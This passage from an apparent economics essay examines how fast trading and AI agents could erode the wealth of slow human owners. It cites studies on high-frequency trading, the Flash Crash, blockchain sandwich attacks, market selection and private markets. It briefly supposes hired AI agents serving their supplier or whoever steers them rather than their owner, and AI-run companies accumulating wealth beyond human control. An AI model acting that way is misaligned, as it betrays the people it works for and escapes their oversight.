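However, the fast traders may not have caused the whole difference. They joined in most heavily when the investor seemed to know something about the company, and in those cases the price would probably have risen anyway. Their profits also account for only a small part of the extra cost. When they traded one standard deviation more in the same direction as an order, the investor paid an extra $4,480 and the fast traders earned an extra $850. Van Kervel and Menkveld do not claim to show causation. They add that human brokers could exploit large orders long before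 computers arrived, perhaps more easily, because brokers saw their clients' orders directly.

A Canadian rule change is better evidence about cause. It acted as a tax on high-frequency traders' orders, so they sent fewer. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, found that spreads widened after the change but large trades moved prices less, especially when the investor was well informed. High-frequency trading therefore seems to make small, uninformed trades cheaper and large, informed ones more expensive. It might help the couple when they sell shares themselves but hurt them when their pension plan's manager makes a large trade based on good information.

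Other researchers found no harm to large investors. In *High-Frequency Trading and the Execution Costs of Institutional Investors*, Brogaard, Hendershott and colleagues (2014) studied upgrades that made the London exchange faster. High-frequency trading increased after each upgrade, but institutions' costs did not change. The Bank of Canada's *High-Frequency Trading and Institutional Trading Costs* (2020) found that institutions trading Canadian bond futures paid less after several new high-frequency firms entered the market in 2011 and competition increased. *Algorithmic Trading and Market Quality* (2021), which covers many countries, links computerised trading to lower costs for institutions but also to larger short-term price swings.

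Putniņš and Barbara (2020) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. They used an Australian regulator's records to follow 187 very active trading accounts that together did about half of all trading. Some were high-frequency traders and others were slower programs. They estimated whether large investors' costs rose or fell when each account was active, and used simulations to allow for accounts that looked harmful or helpful by chance.

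The accounts fell into two groups. One group raised the cost of large orders by more than 10 basis points, roughly doubling it and adding about $437 million a year in total. The other reduced costs by a similar amount, so the average effect was close to zero. An investor whose orders mostly met the harmful accounts could still lose a lot.

Putniņš and Barbara found no evidence that the harmful accounts were faster. A large order can take hours or days to fill, so a trader doesn't need to react in a thousandth of a second to exploit it. The harmful accounts tended to trade in the same direction as the large investors, sometimes only because they were responding to the same news. The helpful ones were more likely to hold shares overnight, which let them take the other side of an order for longer.

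The most worrying finding about fast trading for human owners is that large investors lost the most money when others could predict what they would do next. AI agents could become much better at predicting this than the programs of the 2010s. An index fund is especially predictable because anyone can read the list of companies it has to buy. A rise in these costs might not appear in the bid-ask spread, which regulators and researchers have often relied on. Menkveld argues that they should watch what investors pay for whole orders instead.

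### Effects on the companies people own

Fast trading could also affect owners by changing what companies pay to raise money. *The speed premium* (Aquilina, Ibikunle and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2010 upgrade that made Nasdaq, one of the two main American exchanges, faster. It compares companies listed there with similar companies on the New York Stock Exchange. After the upgrade, the return that shareholders required from the Nasdaq companies rose by about 4.1% on one measure and 7.5% on another. These are relative increases, and the 4.1% rise amounts to 0.14 percentage points a quarter.

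In their explanation, high-frequency traders respond to the same market-wide news in many shares at once. Shares that used to move fairly independently then rise and fall with the market, so they become less useful for spreading risk, and investors want a higher return for holding them. But investors wanted a lower return on the most easily traded shares, because high-frequency traders made them even easier to sell. According to the October 2026 revision of the paper, companies whose shares had been relatively insensitive to the market also invested less after the upgrade, while those with the most easily traded shares invested relatively more.

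When investors require a higher return, they pay less for a share. For a company whose income grows by 3% a year, a 4.1% increase in the required return, from 8% to about 8.33% a year, would cut the share price by about 6%. That drop is more than a thousand times the cost of latency arbitrage on a single trade.

Owners of a whole-market index fund would probably not suffer such a loss. Sensitivity is measured relative to the market, so its average across all shares, weighted by their value, is always 1, and if some companies become more sensitive, others must become less so. The value of the couple's fund would fall only if investors demanded a higher return on shares in general, and a comparison between two American exchanges cannot show whether they did. The evidence for individual companies is also mixed. After an earlier Nasdaq upgrade, in 2005, only one of the two measures showed a clear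 increase.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled American markets. That afternoon a large investor's program sold 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* by Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered.

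Many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy had stopped trading. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how some firms' trading systems shut down automatically when prices moved sharply. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, how much the firm could afford to lose and whether the exchanges might later cancel its trades. Without these firms, some sell orders matched with stub quotes, which were placeholder offers to buy for as little as one cent. Market makers never expected to trade at these prices and had posted them only because the rules required them to quote a price at all times.

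In the futures market, an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, futures prices steadied and began to recover. Individual shares had no such safeguard, and some went on falling. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, but the fastest trading programs in London in 2015 could have reacted more than 170,000 times in that period.

After the market closed, the exchanges and Finra, the body that oversees American brokers, cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. They cancelled only trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2.40 pm, and let many others at very low prices stand. Suppose two investors had each told a broker to sell a $50 share if its price dropped sharply. The one whose share sold at $19 would have got it back, while the one whose share sold at $21 would have lost $29. Traders could not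 know the cutoff in advance. In the official report, which TraderPlanet quotes, regulators said that many people they interviewed complained that the process was not transparent, and that doubts about cancellation could make traders less willing to buy.

The ownership records did not fail. The British government paper *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes* notes that the fall and recovery took about 20 minutes and reflected a temporary shortage of buyers, not a change in what the companies were worth. Shareholders who did not sell that afternoon lost nothing. The losses fell on people who sold at the bottom, often through standing instructions they could not withdraw in time.

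The existing circuit breakers, rules that stop trading after a large fall, had not been triggered because they required a 10% drop in the market. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7% and set further ones at 13% and 20%, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*. They introduced trial circuit breakers for individual shares in June 2010. In April 2011, the exchanges filed a plan to replace these with "limit up-limit down" rules, according to an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator. These rules prevent a share from trading outside a band around its recent price and pause trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band.

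The new rules needed adjustment too. On 24 August 2015, the bands halted trading 1,529 times, according to an exchange executive in Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan 'Clearly Erroneous' Revamp* (2016). Many of the pauses were unnecessary. After the exchanges changed how they set a share's first reference price of the day, pauses became more than 75% less frequent, according to Hughes's *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*. The market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust the bands for the year, but the exchanges were working on bands for overnight trading, when most human owners are asleep.

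These institutions limited losses well once regulators had seen what could go wrong. But regulators needed weeks to introduce the first repair and years to refine it. They could take that time because no equally severe crash happened in the meantime. If AI agents found new ways to disrupt markets every month, each repair might come after several more failures.

### When the order of trades is for sale

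A blockchain is a ledger kept jointly by many computers, which add transactions in batches called blocks. Ethereum, one of the largest, adds a block about every 12 seconds. Many pending trades are publicly visible before they enter a block, so a program can often read a large order before it takes effect, while a fast trader on a stock exchange has to guess that one is coming. Whoever assembles the block decides the sequence of its transactions, and traders pay these block builders to put theirs in a profitable position.

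The best-known way to exploit this is a sandwich attack. Suppose an automated exchange holds 1,000 tokens and $1 million, and sets its price so that the number of tokens times the number of dollars stays constant. A trader offers to spend $20,000 and will accept up to 1% fewer tokens than the current price implies. Without interference, she would get 19.61 tokens.

An attacker's program detects the order and pays to have its own purchase placed just before it. The program spends $5,000 on 4.98 tokens, which raises the price. The victim's order then buys only 19.42 tokens, just within her limit, and pushes the price up again. The program sells its 4.98 tokens for about $5,200, making about $200 before fees, and the victim loses almost exactly that amount.

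She lost 1% of her trade, about 190 times the rate that latency arbitrage costs investors in London. This compares one successful attack with an average over all trades, so it does not mean that blockchain trading as a whole is 190 times as costly. Many users avoid attacks by sending orders privately to block builders or by setting tighter limits. But a user who makes a mistake can lose nearly all the money in a trade. In March 2025 someone exchanged about $221,000 of one dollar-backed token for another on Ethereum and received only about $5,300. The attacker kept roughly $8,000 after paying around $200,000 to the builder of the block. Some observers suspected that the trade was staged to launder money, but the blockchain would have executed a genuine mistake in the same way.

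Exchange officials cancelled trades after the close in 2010, but no official could cancel that trade. Ethereum's users agreed to rewrite the ledger in 2016 after a huge theft, but they don't do this routinely, and they don't do it for bad trades.

The rules aren't always clear, either. American prosecutors charged two brothers with fraud, alleging that in 2023 they tricked several sandwich programs out of about $25 million in 12 seconds. The defence argued that the brothers had only outwitted predatory traders in a market that had no rules against it. The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025.

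Blockchain trading shows how fast traders behave when few rules restrain them and mistakes usually can't be reversed. They compete fiercely, as they do in London, but competition doesn't return the victim's money. In the March 2025 trade, most of it went to whoever controlled the order of transactions.

### Slowing the race down

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. The American exchange IEX sends orders through a coil of optical fibre about 60 kilometres long, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. During that time, IEX can update the prices of certain waiting orders to match prices elsewhere, so a fast trader's order arrives too late to trade at the old price.

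Some exchanges have delayed only the traders who want to take an existing offer, so that market makers have time to withdraw it. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced such a delay, of one to three thousandths of a second. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and their co-authors found that it helped market makers on Alpha avoid losses but raised trading costs across the Canadian market. Market makers could withdraw their offers when a large order was on its way, which protected them at the expense of the investor who had placed it. Regulators disagree about such designs. The SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016 but rejected a one-sided delay at another American exchange in 2020.

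Frequent batch auctions would change the market more thoroughly. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, perhaps a second, and then carry out all the trades at one price. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its offer at $50.01. If it didn't, the three buyers would have to bid against one another, which would push the price up towards $50.03. A lead of 10 millionths of a second would help only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction. With one auction a second, that would happen with one piece of news in 100,000.

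In 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced the batch auctions it held throughout the day with continuous trading. Chicago Booth Review's *A Market without HFT?* (2023) describes two studies of the results. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko found that trading increased because fast traders were trading on outdated prices before slower traders could update them, and that overall trading costs rose. Lee, Riccó and Wang found that individual investors lost more in small and medium-sized companies, while fast investors gained. But those companies' share prices also rose and reflected information better, so these researchers still preferred continuous trading.

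After European regulators restricted private trading venues in 2018, more trading took place in batch auctions. Slower traders lost less to faster ones, according to work by Zhang and Ibikunle described in Chicago Booth Review. But Zhang and Ibikunle also linked the restrictions to shares being harder to trade and prices being less informative. Batch auctions appear to reduce slower traders' losses, but it is less certain whether investors as a whole benefit.

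Exchanges may be reluctant to adopt even a good design. *Will the Market Fix the Market?* models competing exchanges that earn little from trading fees, because competition keeps those fees low, but profit from selling fast data and connections. An exchange that ended the race for speed would lose this income.

All these remedies work by giving slightly slower machines time to catch up with the fastest ones. One second is enough for a market maker whose program is a thousandth of a second behind, but it doesn't help a retired couple who check their account once a month. To protect the couple directly, an auction would have to last weeks. In practice the couple depend on someone fast to act for them, but brokers can treat customers' orders worse than their own.

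### Why slow investors have lost so little

The couple's best protection is that they rarely have to trade. The next table shows what they would lose in a year on their $400,000 fund at three cost rates: the London estimate for latency arbitrage, the 12-basis-point gap Menkveld found between large orders that fast traders joined and those they opposed, and the 1% from the sandwich attack.

| Cost of each trade | 5% of the fund traded per year | Whole fund traded once a year | Whole fund traded every working day |
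|---|---|---|---|
| 0.53 basis points | $1 | $21 | $5,300 |
| 12 basis points | $24 | $480 | $104,000 |
| 1% | $200 | $4,000 | $368,000 |

An owner who trades 5% of her holdings a year would hardly notice the loss, even at the blockchain rate. An owner who had to trade everything daily would lose over a quarter of her wealth in a year at the second rate and more than 90% at the third. Slow investors have therefore been safe partly because of good market design and partly because they can go most of the time without trading.

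The couple can't stay out of every market, because they have to buy food, heating and medical care. If they spent $50,000 a year, losing half a basis point on each purchase would cost them $2.50. But if sellers' agents could predict what the couple were willing to pay and charge them 5% more, they would lose $2,500 a year. They could limit this loss by comparing prices, or by having their own agent do it, as long as several competing sellers offered the same goods.

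Shares are also unusually easy to protect. All shares of a given type in a company are identical and have a public price, so investors and regulators can see at once when an offer is far from the market. This is how regulators could choose a 60% cutoff in 2010. A house, a small business or a private loan has no such price. If an agent bought the couple's $350,000 house for $300,000, the couple might never find out it was worth more, and no official would cancel the sale.

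Out-of-date offers are common outside stock markets, and they last much longer. Suppose a couple advertise their house for $350,000, and one night a company announces that it will build a large factory nearby. By 3 am an AI agent has worked out that the house is now worth $400,000 and has sent an acceptance. American law generally treats an advertisement as an invitation to negotiate rather than an offer, so the couple can read the news in the morning and refuse. But if they had authorised a program to accept any bid at the asking price, it would have sold the house for $50,000 less than it was worth. Sellers may use such a program for convenience, and they may come under pressure to do so if buyers' agents prefer sellers who can agree to a deal in seconds.

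Fast traders in the stock market have also had reasons to serve slow ones. They compete for small orders by offering better prices, and they reduce a large buyer's costs when they supply it with shares. In the Australian records, the helpful accounts cancelled out the harm done by the others. Owners could not count on this if a few agents dominated a market, or if many agents running on the same model behaved alike. Regulators would have an early warning if large investors' costs rose while the number of independent firms taking the other side of their orders fell.

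The evidence so far supports holding a broad fund of standard assets in a well-regulated market and trading as little as possible. Slow owners who do this have lost very little to faster traders. But an owner who rarely trades also rarely buys anything new, and in a fast-growing economy much of the wealth might be in companies that her fund does not yet own.

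## How new wealth could bypass existing owners

If most growth happened outside their fund, the Columbus couple could keep everything they own for 30 years and still end up with a tiny fraction of their original share of wealth.

### The arithmetic of a shrinking share

An owner's share of all wealth depends on the gap between two growth rates:

share at time *t* = starting share × *e*^(−gap × *t*)

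The gap is the growth rate of total wealth minus the growth rate of the owner's wealth after spending. If the couple earn 8% a year after inflation and spend 4%, their wealth grows by 4% a year. If total wealth grows by 14% a year, the gap is 10 percentage points. After 30 years their $1 million has become $3.3 million, but total wealth is 67 times as large, so their share of it has fallen to a twentieth of what it was.

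| Gap (percentage points a year) | Time for the share to halve | Part of the share left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 years | 74% |
| 3 | 23 years | 41% |
| 10 | 7 years | 5% |
| 30 | 2 years and 4 months | 0.01% |

The couple's wealth can fall behind even if their investments earn the same return as everyone else's. If they spent 4% of their wealth a year while the average owner spent 1%, their wealth would grow 3 percentage points a year more slowly than the average owner's. New assets that belong to someone else from the start widen the gap.

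### When a smaller share hurts

The couple would be richer than before with $3.3 million, so their smaller share would hurt them mainly when they had to bid against wealthier agents for scarce resources such as land or energy.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put natural resources' share of global income at about 5%, not counting the high value of urban land. If land keeps its part of that share, total land rent rises as fast as total income, and so does the rent on each plot, because the supply of land is nearly fixed. If income grew 67-fold along with wealth, rents would too, while the couple's spending would rise only 3.3-fold. A plot that took 5% of their budget at the start would take all of it after 30 years.

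The supply of energy is less fixed, because agents can build power stations. But if demand for electricity outgrew supply for several years, richer agents could outbid households for it. The couple are safer with land because, unlike tenants, they own the plot under their house, though a property tax that rose with its value could still force them to sell.

Human owners could also become poorer in absolute terms, because small, fast-growing firms expand largely by taking customers from established ones, as Trammell and Patel note. One advantage of a shrinking human share is that agents would gain less by seizing it.

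### Capital that no longer needs workers

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future.

Their reason is that capital has always needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when rich people accumulated hammers, the return on each one fell and wages rose. This limited how far saving alone could concentrate income. Owners of capital have usually received 20% to 40% of income in developed countries. But if robots can use the hammers, owners can keep adding capital without running short of workers, and their share of income can rise towards 100%.

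Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a similar result with a formal model. Once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, a worker earns at most what it would cost to do the same work with computing power. Wages stay above zero and on average exceed what people earned before, but they stop rising with output. Restrepo bounds labour's share of income by comparing the total computing power available with the amount needed to replace all human workers.

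Judging by the numbers he cites, this could take a long time. On the highest estimate of the brain's computing power, replacing eight billion people would take about 10^28 operations per second, while the world's computers manage about 10^21. Labour's share would be certain to fall below 1% only after computing power had grown roughly a billionfold. It could fall much sooner if replacing a worker took less computing power than the highest estimate implies.

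Neither forecast is evidence that agents would respect property. Trammell and Patel conclude that the richest and most patient investors would eventually own nearly everything, but this depends on their assumption that owners suffer "no wealth shocks", such as wars or confiscation.

They expect homes to gain little value. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but an ordinary house does not help produce chips, robots or energy. Most of its value comes from a building that slowly wears out or, in cities, from being close to other people. The price of a median American house could instead buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might one day hold solar panels.

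The Columbus couple's house is 35% of their wealth. If the house never gained value while the rest of their wealth grew as fast as everyone else's, their share of total wealth would eventually fall by about 35% and then level off. The share held by a family that owned only such a house would fall towards zero.

Shares should do better, but the fastest growth may happen before ordinary investors can buy any. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% when Trammell and Patel wrote. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to assess. Large investors can pay for their own research into such a firm and will offer more than the public would. By staying private, the firm also avoids publishing details that would help its competitors.

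A company that doubled in value every six months and stayed private for five years would grow about a thousandfold before an index fund could buy it. The fund might pay a fair price and lose nothing, but earlier investors would already have received that gain.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander considers the less worrying possibility that if everyone had an equally good AI adviser, everyone might earn the same return and shares of wealth would stay roughly the same. Trammell and Patel agree that exceptional investing skill would stop mattering, but equal advice does not give investors equal access to investments. When they wrote, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's company xAI and an American with an ordinary retirement account could not. They add that public companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, and that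 AI might make private firms easier to value. If the 19% figure kept rising anyway, that would be an early sign that ordinary owners were missing more of the growth.

### How voluntary trade can ruin an investor

Owners can also lose nearly everything to better-informed investors in a market where property is secure and nobody has to trade. Economists call this market selection. Suppose that in each round either event A or event B happens, and A has a 70% chance. One investor knows this. Another believes the chance is 80%, as does one of the simulated investors in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025). Each of the two investors splits all their wealth between a security that pays if A happens and one that pays if B happens, according to their beliefs.

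If they start with equal wealth, the price of the A security is the average of their beliefs, or 75 cents for each dollar it pays. If A happens, the mistaken investor's wealth grows by 7% and the accurate investor's falls by 7%. If B happens, the mistaken investor loses 20% and the accurate one gains 20%. The mistaken investor wins most rounds, but after seven As and three Bs, he has 75 cents for every dollar the accurate investor has, and this ratio halves about every 25 rounds.

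The share formula applies here too, with a gap of 2.8% per round. The loss depends on the number of bets rather than the time that passes. If the bets were settled once a year, the ratio would take about 25 years to halve, but if they were settled every working day, it would take five weeks. Faster agents could make such frequent settlement possible.

Blume and Easley showed in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) that when people can trade on every possible event, only their beliefs and patience determine who survives in the long run. Patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. In the example, if the mistaken investor reinvested 98% of his wealth each round and the accurate one only 95%, the mistaken investor would eventually own almost everything.

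Blume and Easley found that the result can also fail when people cannot trade on every event, and no real market lets them do so. In *The Market Organism* (2006), they warned that it may fail if the economy grows too quickly. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) adds that it fails when investors die and new ones replace them, because the accurate ones die before their better judgement has paid off. Software need not die, so people might lose this protection against agents that invest better than they do.

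An intelligent agent could still lose. Easley and colleagues found that a sophisticated learner whose list of possible models omits the true one will eventually lose to a simpler learner that assumes less. Agents could ruin one another this way even if their human owners did nothing wrong.

Blume, Cogley and colleagues argue in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (2015) that such losses can justify limits on trading. When two people bet because they disagree, both expect to gain, but at least one is mistaken. Borrowing limits or trading costs can keep the mistaken person from losing too much. But regulators don't know who is mistaken either. In one of the paper's examples, one person thinks an event has a 60% chance and the other thinks 40%. Preventing the bet and giving each a steady income makes both better off only if the true chance is between about 45% and 55%.

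### What an index fund protects

The couple can avoid this contest without knowing anything about A or B. If they divide their money in line with market prices, putting 75% into A and 25% into B, then whichever event happens, they get back what they put in. The formula that Easley and colleagues use for investors' wealth implies that anyone who invests this way keeps the same share of the market, no matter how skilled the other traders are. An index fund does roughly this with company shares.

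Owning the whole market through a fund works only if the fund keeps buying. *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (Pedersen, 2018) considers an investor who bought every share on the main American exchanges in 1926, then neither bought new shares nor reinvested dividends. After ten years, the portfolio had fallen to about 60% of the market's value, having grown about 5 percentage points a year more slowly than the market.

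Index funds also lose some return when they buy newly listed shares. Companies have usually sold shares in initial public offerings for 10% to 20% less than the market price soon afterward. Informed investors apply for the underpriced offerings and avoid the overpriced ones, so a fund that applied for everything would get mostly overpriced shares. A fund that waited for trading to begin would pay the higher market price. Pedersen estimates the loss at about 0.18% a year, based on new listings worth 1.2% of the market each year and an average discount of 15%.

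Funds lose more as companies issue, buy back and delist shares. According to Alpha Architect, Marco Sammon and John Shim found that index funds tend to buy high and sell low when they adjust to these changes. A research abstract reproduced by Basilico puts the total loss at 46 to 69 basis points a year, which over 30 years would cost the couple's fund between 13% and 19% of its share. That is a modest price for protection against better-informed traders, but the loss depends on how quickly the market changes. If new listings made up 20% of the market each year and sold at the same 15% discount, listings alone would create a gap of 3 percentage points a year.

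When a company the fund already owns issues new shares, the fund loses no money if they are sold at full value. Suppose a company worth $100 million doubles its number of shares and sells the new ones at full value. The old owners now have half of a $200 million company, so their stake is still worth $100 million. If the company sells the new shares to insiders at half their value, it raises $50 million, and the old owners have half of $150 million. They have lost $25 million although they still hold all their shares. Managers' agents might find many legal ways to arrange such sales, and an index fund that just holds its shares might not notice.

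The fund gives the couple no stake in wealth that isn't on its list. Pedersen points out that nobody can invest passively in private markets, because an investor cannot demand a share of every private deal on the same terms as everyone else.

### Wealth with no shares for sale

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, compares human owners to the aristocrats of the industrial revolution. The aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which factories and railways needed. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their relative power, in many countries peacefully. Most of the growth went to new businesses, which often started with a small loan and expanded by reinvesting their profits, so they never had to sell the aristocrats a large stake.

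Aristocrats also lost the ability to charge tenants the most those tenants could pay. A landlord knew roughly what a farm would yield and could set the rent to take most of the surplus. He knew much less about what a factory on the same land would earn, so the industrialist kept more of the profit. Millidge expects AI agents to have a similar advantage over human investors who do not understand the agents' businesses.

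Existing owners could lose most of their share of wealth even if only a little new wealth bypasses them at a time. Suppose each round of growth dwarfs all earlier wealth, and whoever owns wealth at the start of a round gets 99% of what is new. After 100 rounds, the original owners would have 37% of the total. Millidge thinks owners today probably get less than half of new wealth, and at one half, the original owners would have 3% after five rounds. Faster growth would shorten the rounds, so their share would fall sooner.

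The comparison shows how a class of owners can decline, but it was other humans who overtook the aristocrats. If a human founder owns the company that outgrows the couple's fund, the couple's share of wealth shrinks, but the share held by humans as a whole does not. That total share would shrink only if wealth built up somewhere no human had a claim to it.

Agents that cannot legally own property could still control it through a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it with no human members. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, often 90 days. Lawyers have discussed getting around this by having two companies own each other. A court might well refuse to accept either arrangement, but only if someone with a reason to care brought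 a case.

Such a company would have no shares for the couple's fund to buy and no shareholders spending its profits. If it started with $1 million and earned the same return as the couple, who spend 4% a year, it would be more than three times as rich as the couple after 30 years.

Foundations, which have no shareholders either, already own large companies. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker of the same name. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel note that this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. Human trustees still control foundations and have to pursue a stated purpose. If agents made all the decisions and the trustees only signed off on them, wealth could build up beyond human control without any change in the law.

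Growth could also move abroad. Companies now need to be near skilled workers, but a factory run by robots could go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries who starts putting all new investment into one of them. At a 5% return, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At a 100% return, this takes less than a year. An American index fund would miss much of the growth that moved abroad. A global fund would capture more of it, provided the new host country had a stock market and let foreigners buy shares.

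Trammell and Patel also mention international waters and outer space, where no country has jurisdiction. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming the Moon or an asteroid as territory. But an American law of 2015 lets citizens own whatever they extract there, so the first company to mine an asteroid could keep the metal and owe the rest of humanity nothing. The Law of the Sea treaty instead calls minerals on the international seabed the common heritage of mankind. The United States never ratified it, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for companies that want to mine there.

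### Giving people a claim on new wealth

The simplest remedy is to let ordinary savers invest in private markets. In August 2025 Trump directed regulators by executive order to make it easier for workplace retirement accounts to offer private equity and similar assets. Access alone may not help much, because a traditional private fund charges 2% a year and a fifth of the profits, which turns a 12% return into 8%. Its managers may also keep the best deals for large clients and offer small savers what is left, as happens with new listings. The couple's pension plan can already buy private assets, but because it pays them a fixed $20,000, any gain would go to their former employer.

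Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest small depositors' money more freely, and making it easier for fast-growing firms to go public or harder for them to stay private. They also suggest requiring rich individuals to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, which would slow the growth of the largest fortunes. They cite a 2025 proposal by Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few large public companies, regulated like utilities. Index funds could then buy shares in the most valuable firms, but people with no savings would still own nothing.

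A public wealth fund can include those people. Norway's was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and has earned a little over 6% a year since 1998. The government aims to spend no more than about 3% of it a year. The fund owns roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares, but in 2024 the government refused to let it invest in private companies generally, so it could miss the same early growth as the Columbus couple.

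Norway's timing may be more useful to copy than its investments. Norway claimed the resources under its part of the North Sea in 1963, six years before drillers found the first large oil field, so nobody had to give up an existing fortune. Governments could similarly take a stake in each new AI company when it is founded. If a fund received 10% of every new company and later share sales did not dilute its stake, the public's share would settle near 10% even if new companies came to make up almost all wealth. Without such a rule, the public's share could fall towards zero. The rule would not reach companies based abroad or without shares.

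OpenAI once gave the public a claim of this kind. According to Alexander, investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that went to a nonprofit. In October 2025 the company replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave its foundation a stake of about 26%. The cap protected the public better if new wealth far exceeded existing wealth. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under the cap. If the company eventually paid out $10 trillion, the foundation would have received $9 trillion under the old rule but would get $2.6 trillion under the new one, assuming no dilution. If the company paid out only $1 trillion, the foundation would have received nothing under the old rule and would now get $260 billion.

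Other American plans are much smaller or less definite. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, and that August the government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in return for grants it had mostly already promised. Anthropic's list of policy ideas from October 2025 included national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Under a law passed in July 2025, the government puts $1,000 into a stock index account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. With about 3.6 million births a year, this costs about $3.6 billion annually, or 0.002% of American household wealth.

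Legislators may also control how much of a public fund's income people receive. Alaska has saved part of its oil revenue since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, although prices more than tripled in between and the fund grew to more than $80 billion. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that legislators could decide each year how much to pay. Alaskans share in the oil wealth, but they don't own the fund the way the couple own their shares.

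Owners who want more of the new wealth than a public fund provides will have to find it themselves. An index fund can follow a published list, but in private markets someone has to choose the companies, negotiate the terms and watch the managers. If those markets moved at the agents' speed, the couple would almost certainly have to hire an agent to do this work.

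## Whether AI agents hired by owners would serve them

Most savers could not value a company or trade against a fast program, but they can pay someone who can. Owners could likewise hire AI agents to deal with other AI agents. If the Columbus couple had an agent as quick and clever as the ones it dealt with, it would read about the new factory at 3 am and raise the price of their house before a buyer's agent could accept the old price. The couple could go on checking their accounts once a month.

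Hiring AI agents is probably the best answer to the worry about speed, but it works only if the agent acts for the owner who hired it, and not for the firm that supplies it or a stranger who has learned how to steer it. The agent also has to be about as capable as the agents on the other side. Since it can fail to meet either condition, the owner needs a way to notice when it does.

### Fast brokers and their customers

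Stock exchanges rent out space in their data centres so that brokers can put servers close to the computer that matches orders. This is called colocation. A broker can use the extra speed for its own trades, its customers' trades or both.

*Broker colocation and the execution costs of customer and proprietary orders* (Sagade, Scharnowski and Westheide, 2026) compares the costs of executing customers' orders and brokers' own orders. It uses records from the European Union's securities regulator covering 83 shares from eight countries in May 2013. The researchers reconstructed 11,724 large orders by 139 exchange members from these records. The average order was worth about €570,000 and took about five trading hours to complete.

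Colocation cut the cost of a large order by about 6 basis points when brokers traded for themselves, but customers of colocated brokers got no such saving. Among firms that traded both for themselves and for customers, a customer's order cost almost 9 basis points more than a similar order the firm placed for itself, or about €500 on an average order. That difference is more than 15 times what London investors lost to latency arbitrage. The 2022 version of the paper scaled up from its sample to estimate that the extra cost to customers of colocated brokers was more than €300 million a year.

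Customers paid more at 14 of the 18 brokers that traded in both ways on exchanges where they had colocated servers, so a few bad firms do not explain the result.

The brokers seem to have watched their own orders more closely than their customers' orders, submitting and revising them more often for each trade completed. Customers' orders tended to reach the exchange in bursts, at the start of each minute and every ten seconds after that, which suggests programs that run on a timer instead of reacting to the market. Regular bursts are easier for other traders to predict. Sagade and colleagues tested whether brokers were trying to save on exchange fees or to make customers' costs less variable, and found no sign of either.

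Several explanations remain. Brokers may keep their best programs for themselves. Customers may choose poor programs and settings, run their own inferior software through the broker's connection, or insist on finishing a purchase that a broker trading for itself would abandon. The researchers could not assign orders to brokers at random. They do not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and the law gives European brokers a lot of discretion.

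Whatever the cause, a customer could hire a very fast broker and gain nothing from its speed. Orders of this size usually come from professional investors, who can compare brokers and negotiate with them. A retired couple would be less likely to spot the problem.

### What company insiders can take legally

A broker handles one trade at a time, but the people who run a company control all its assets. *Tunneling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) describes how they can abuse this control to move the company's money or assets to themselves. Some tunneling is theft, but much of it is legal. Insiders can sell things to the company at inflated prices, borrow from it at low rates, take over its business opportunities or issue themselves underpriced shares.

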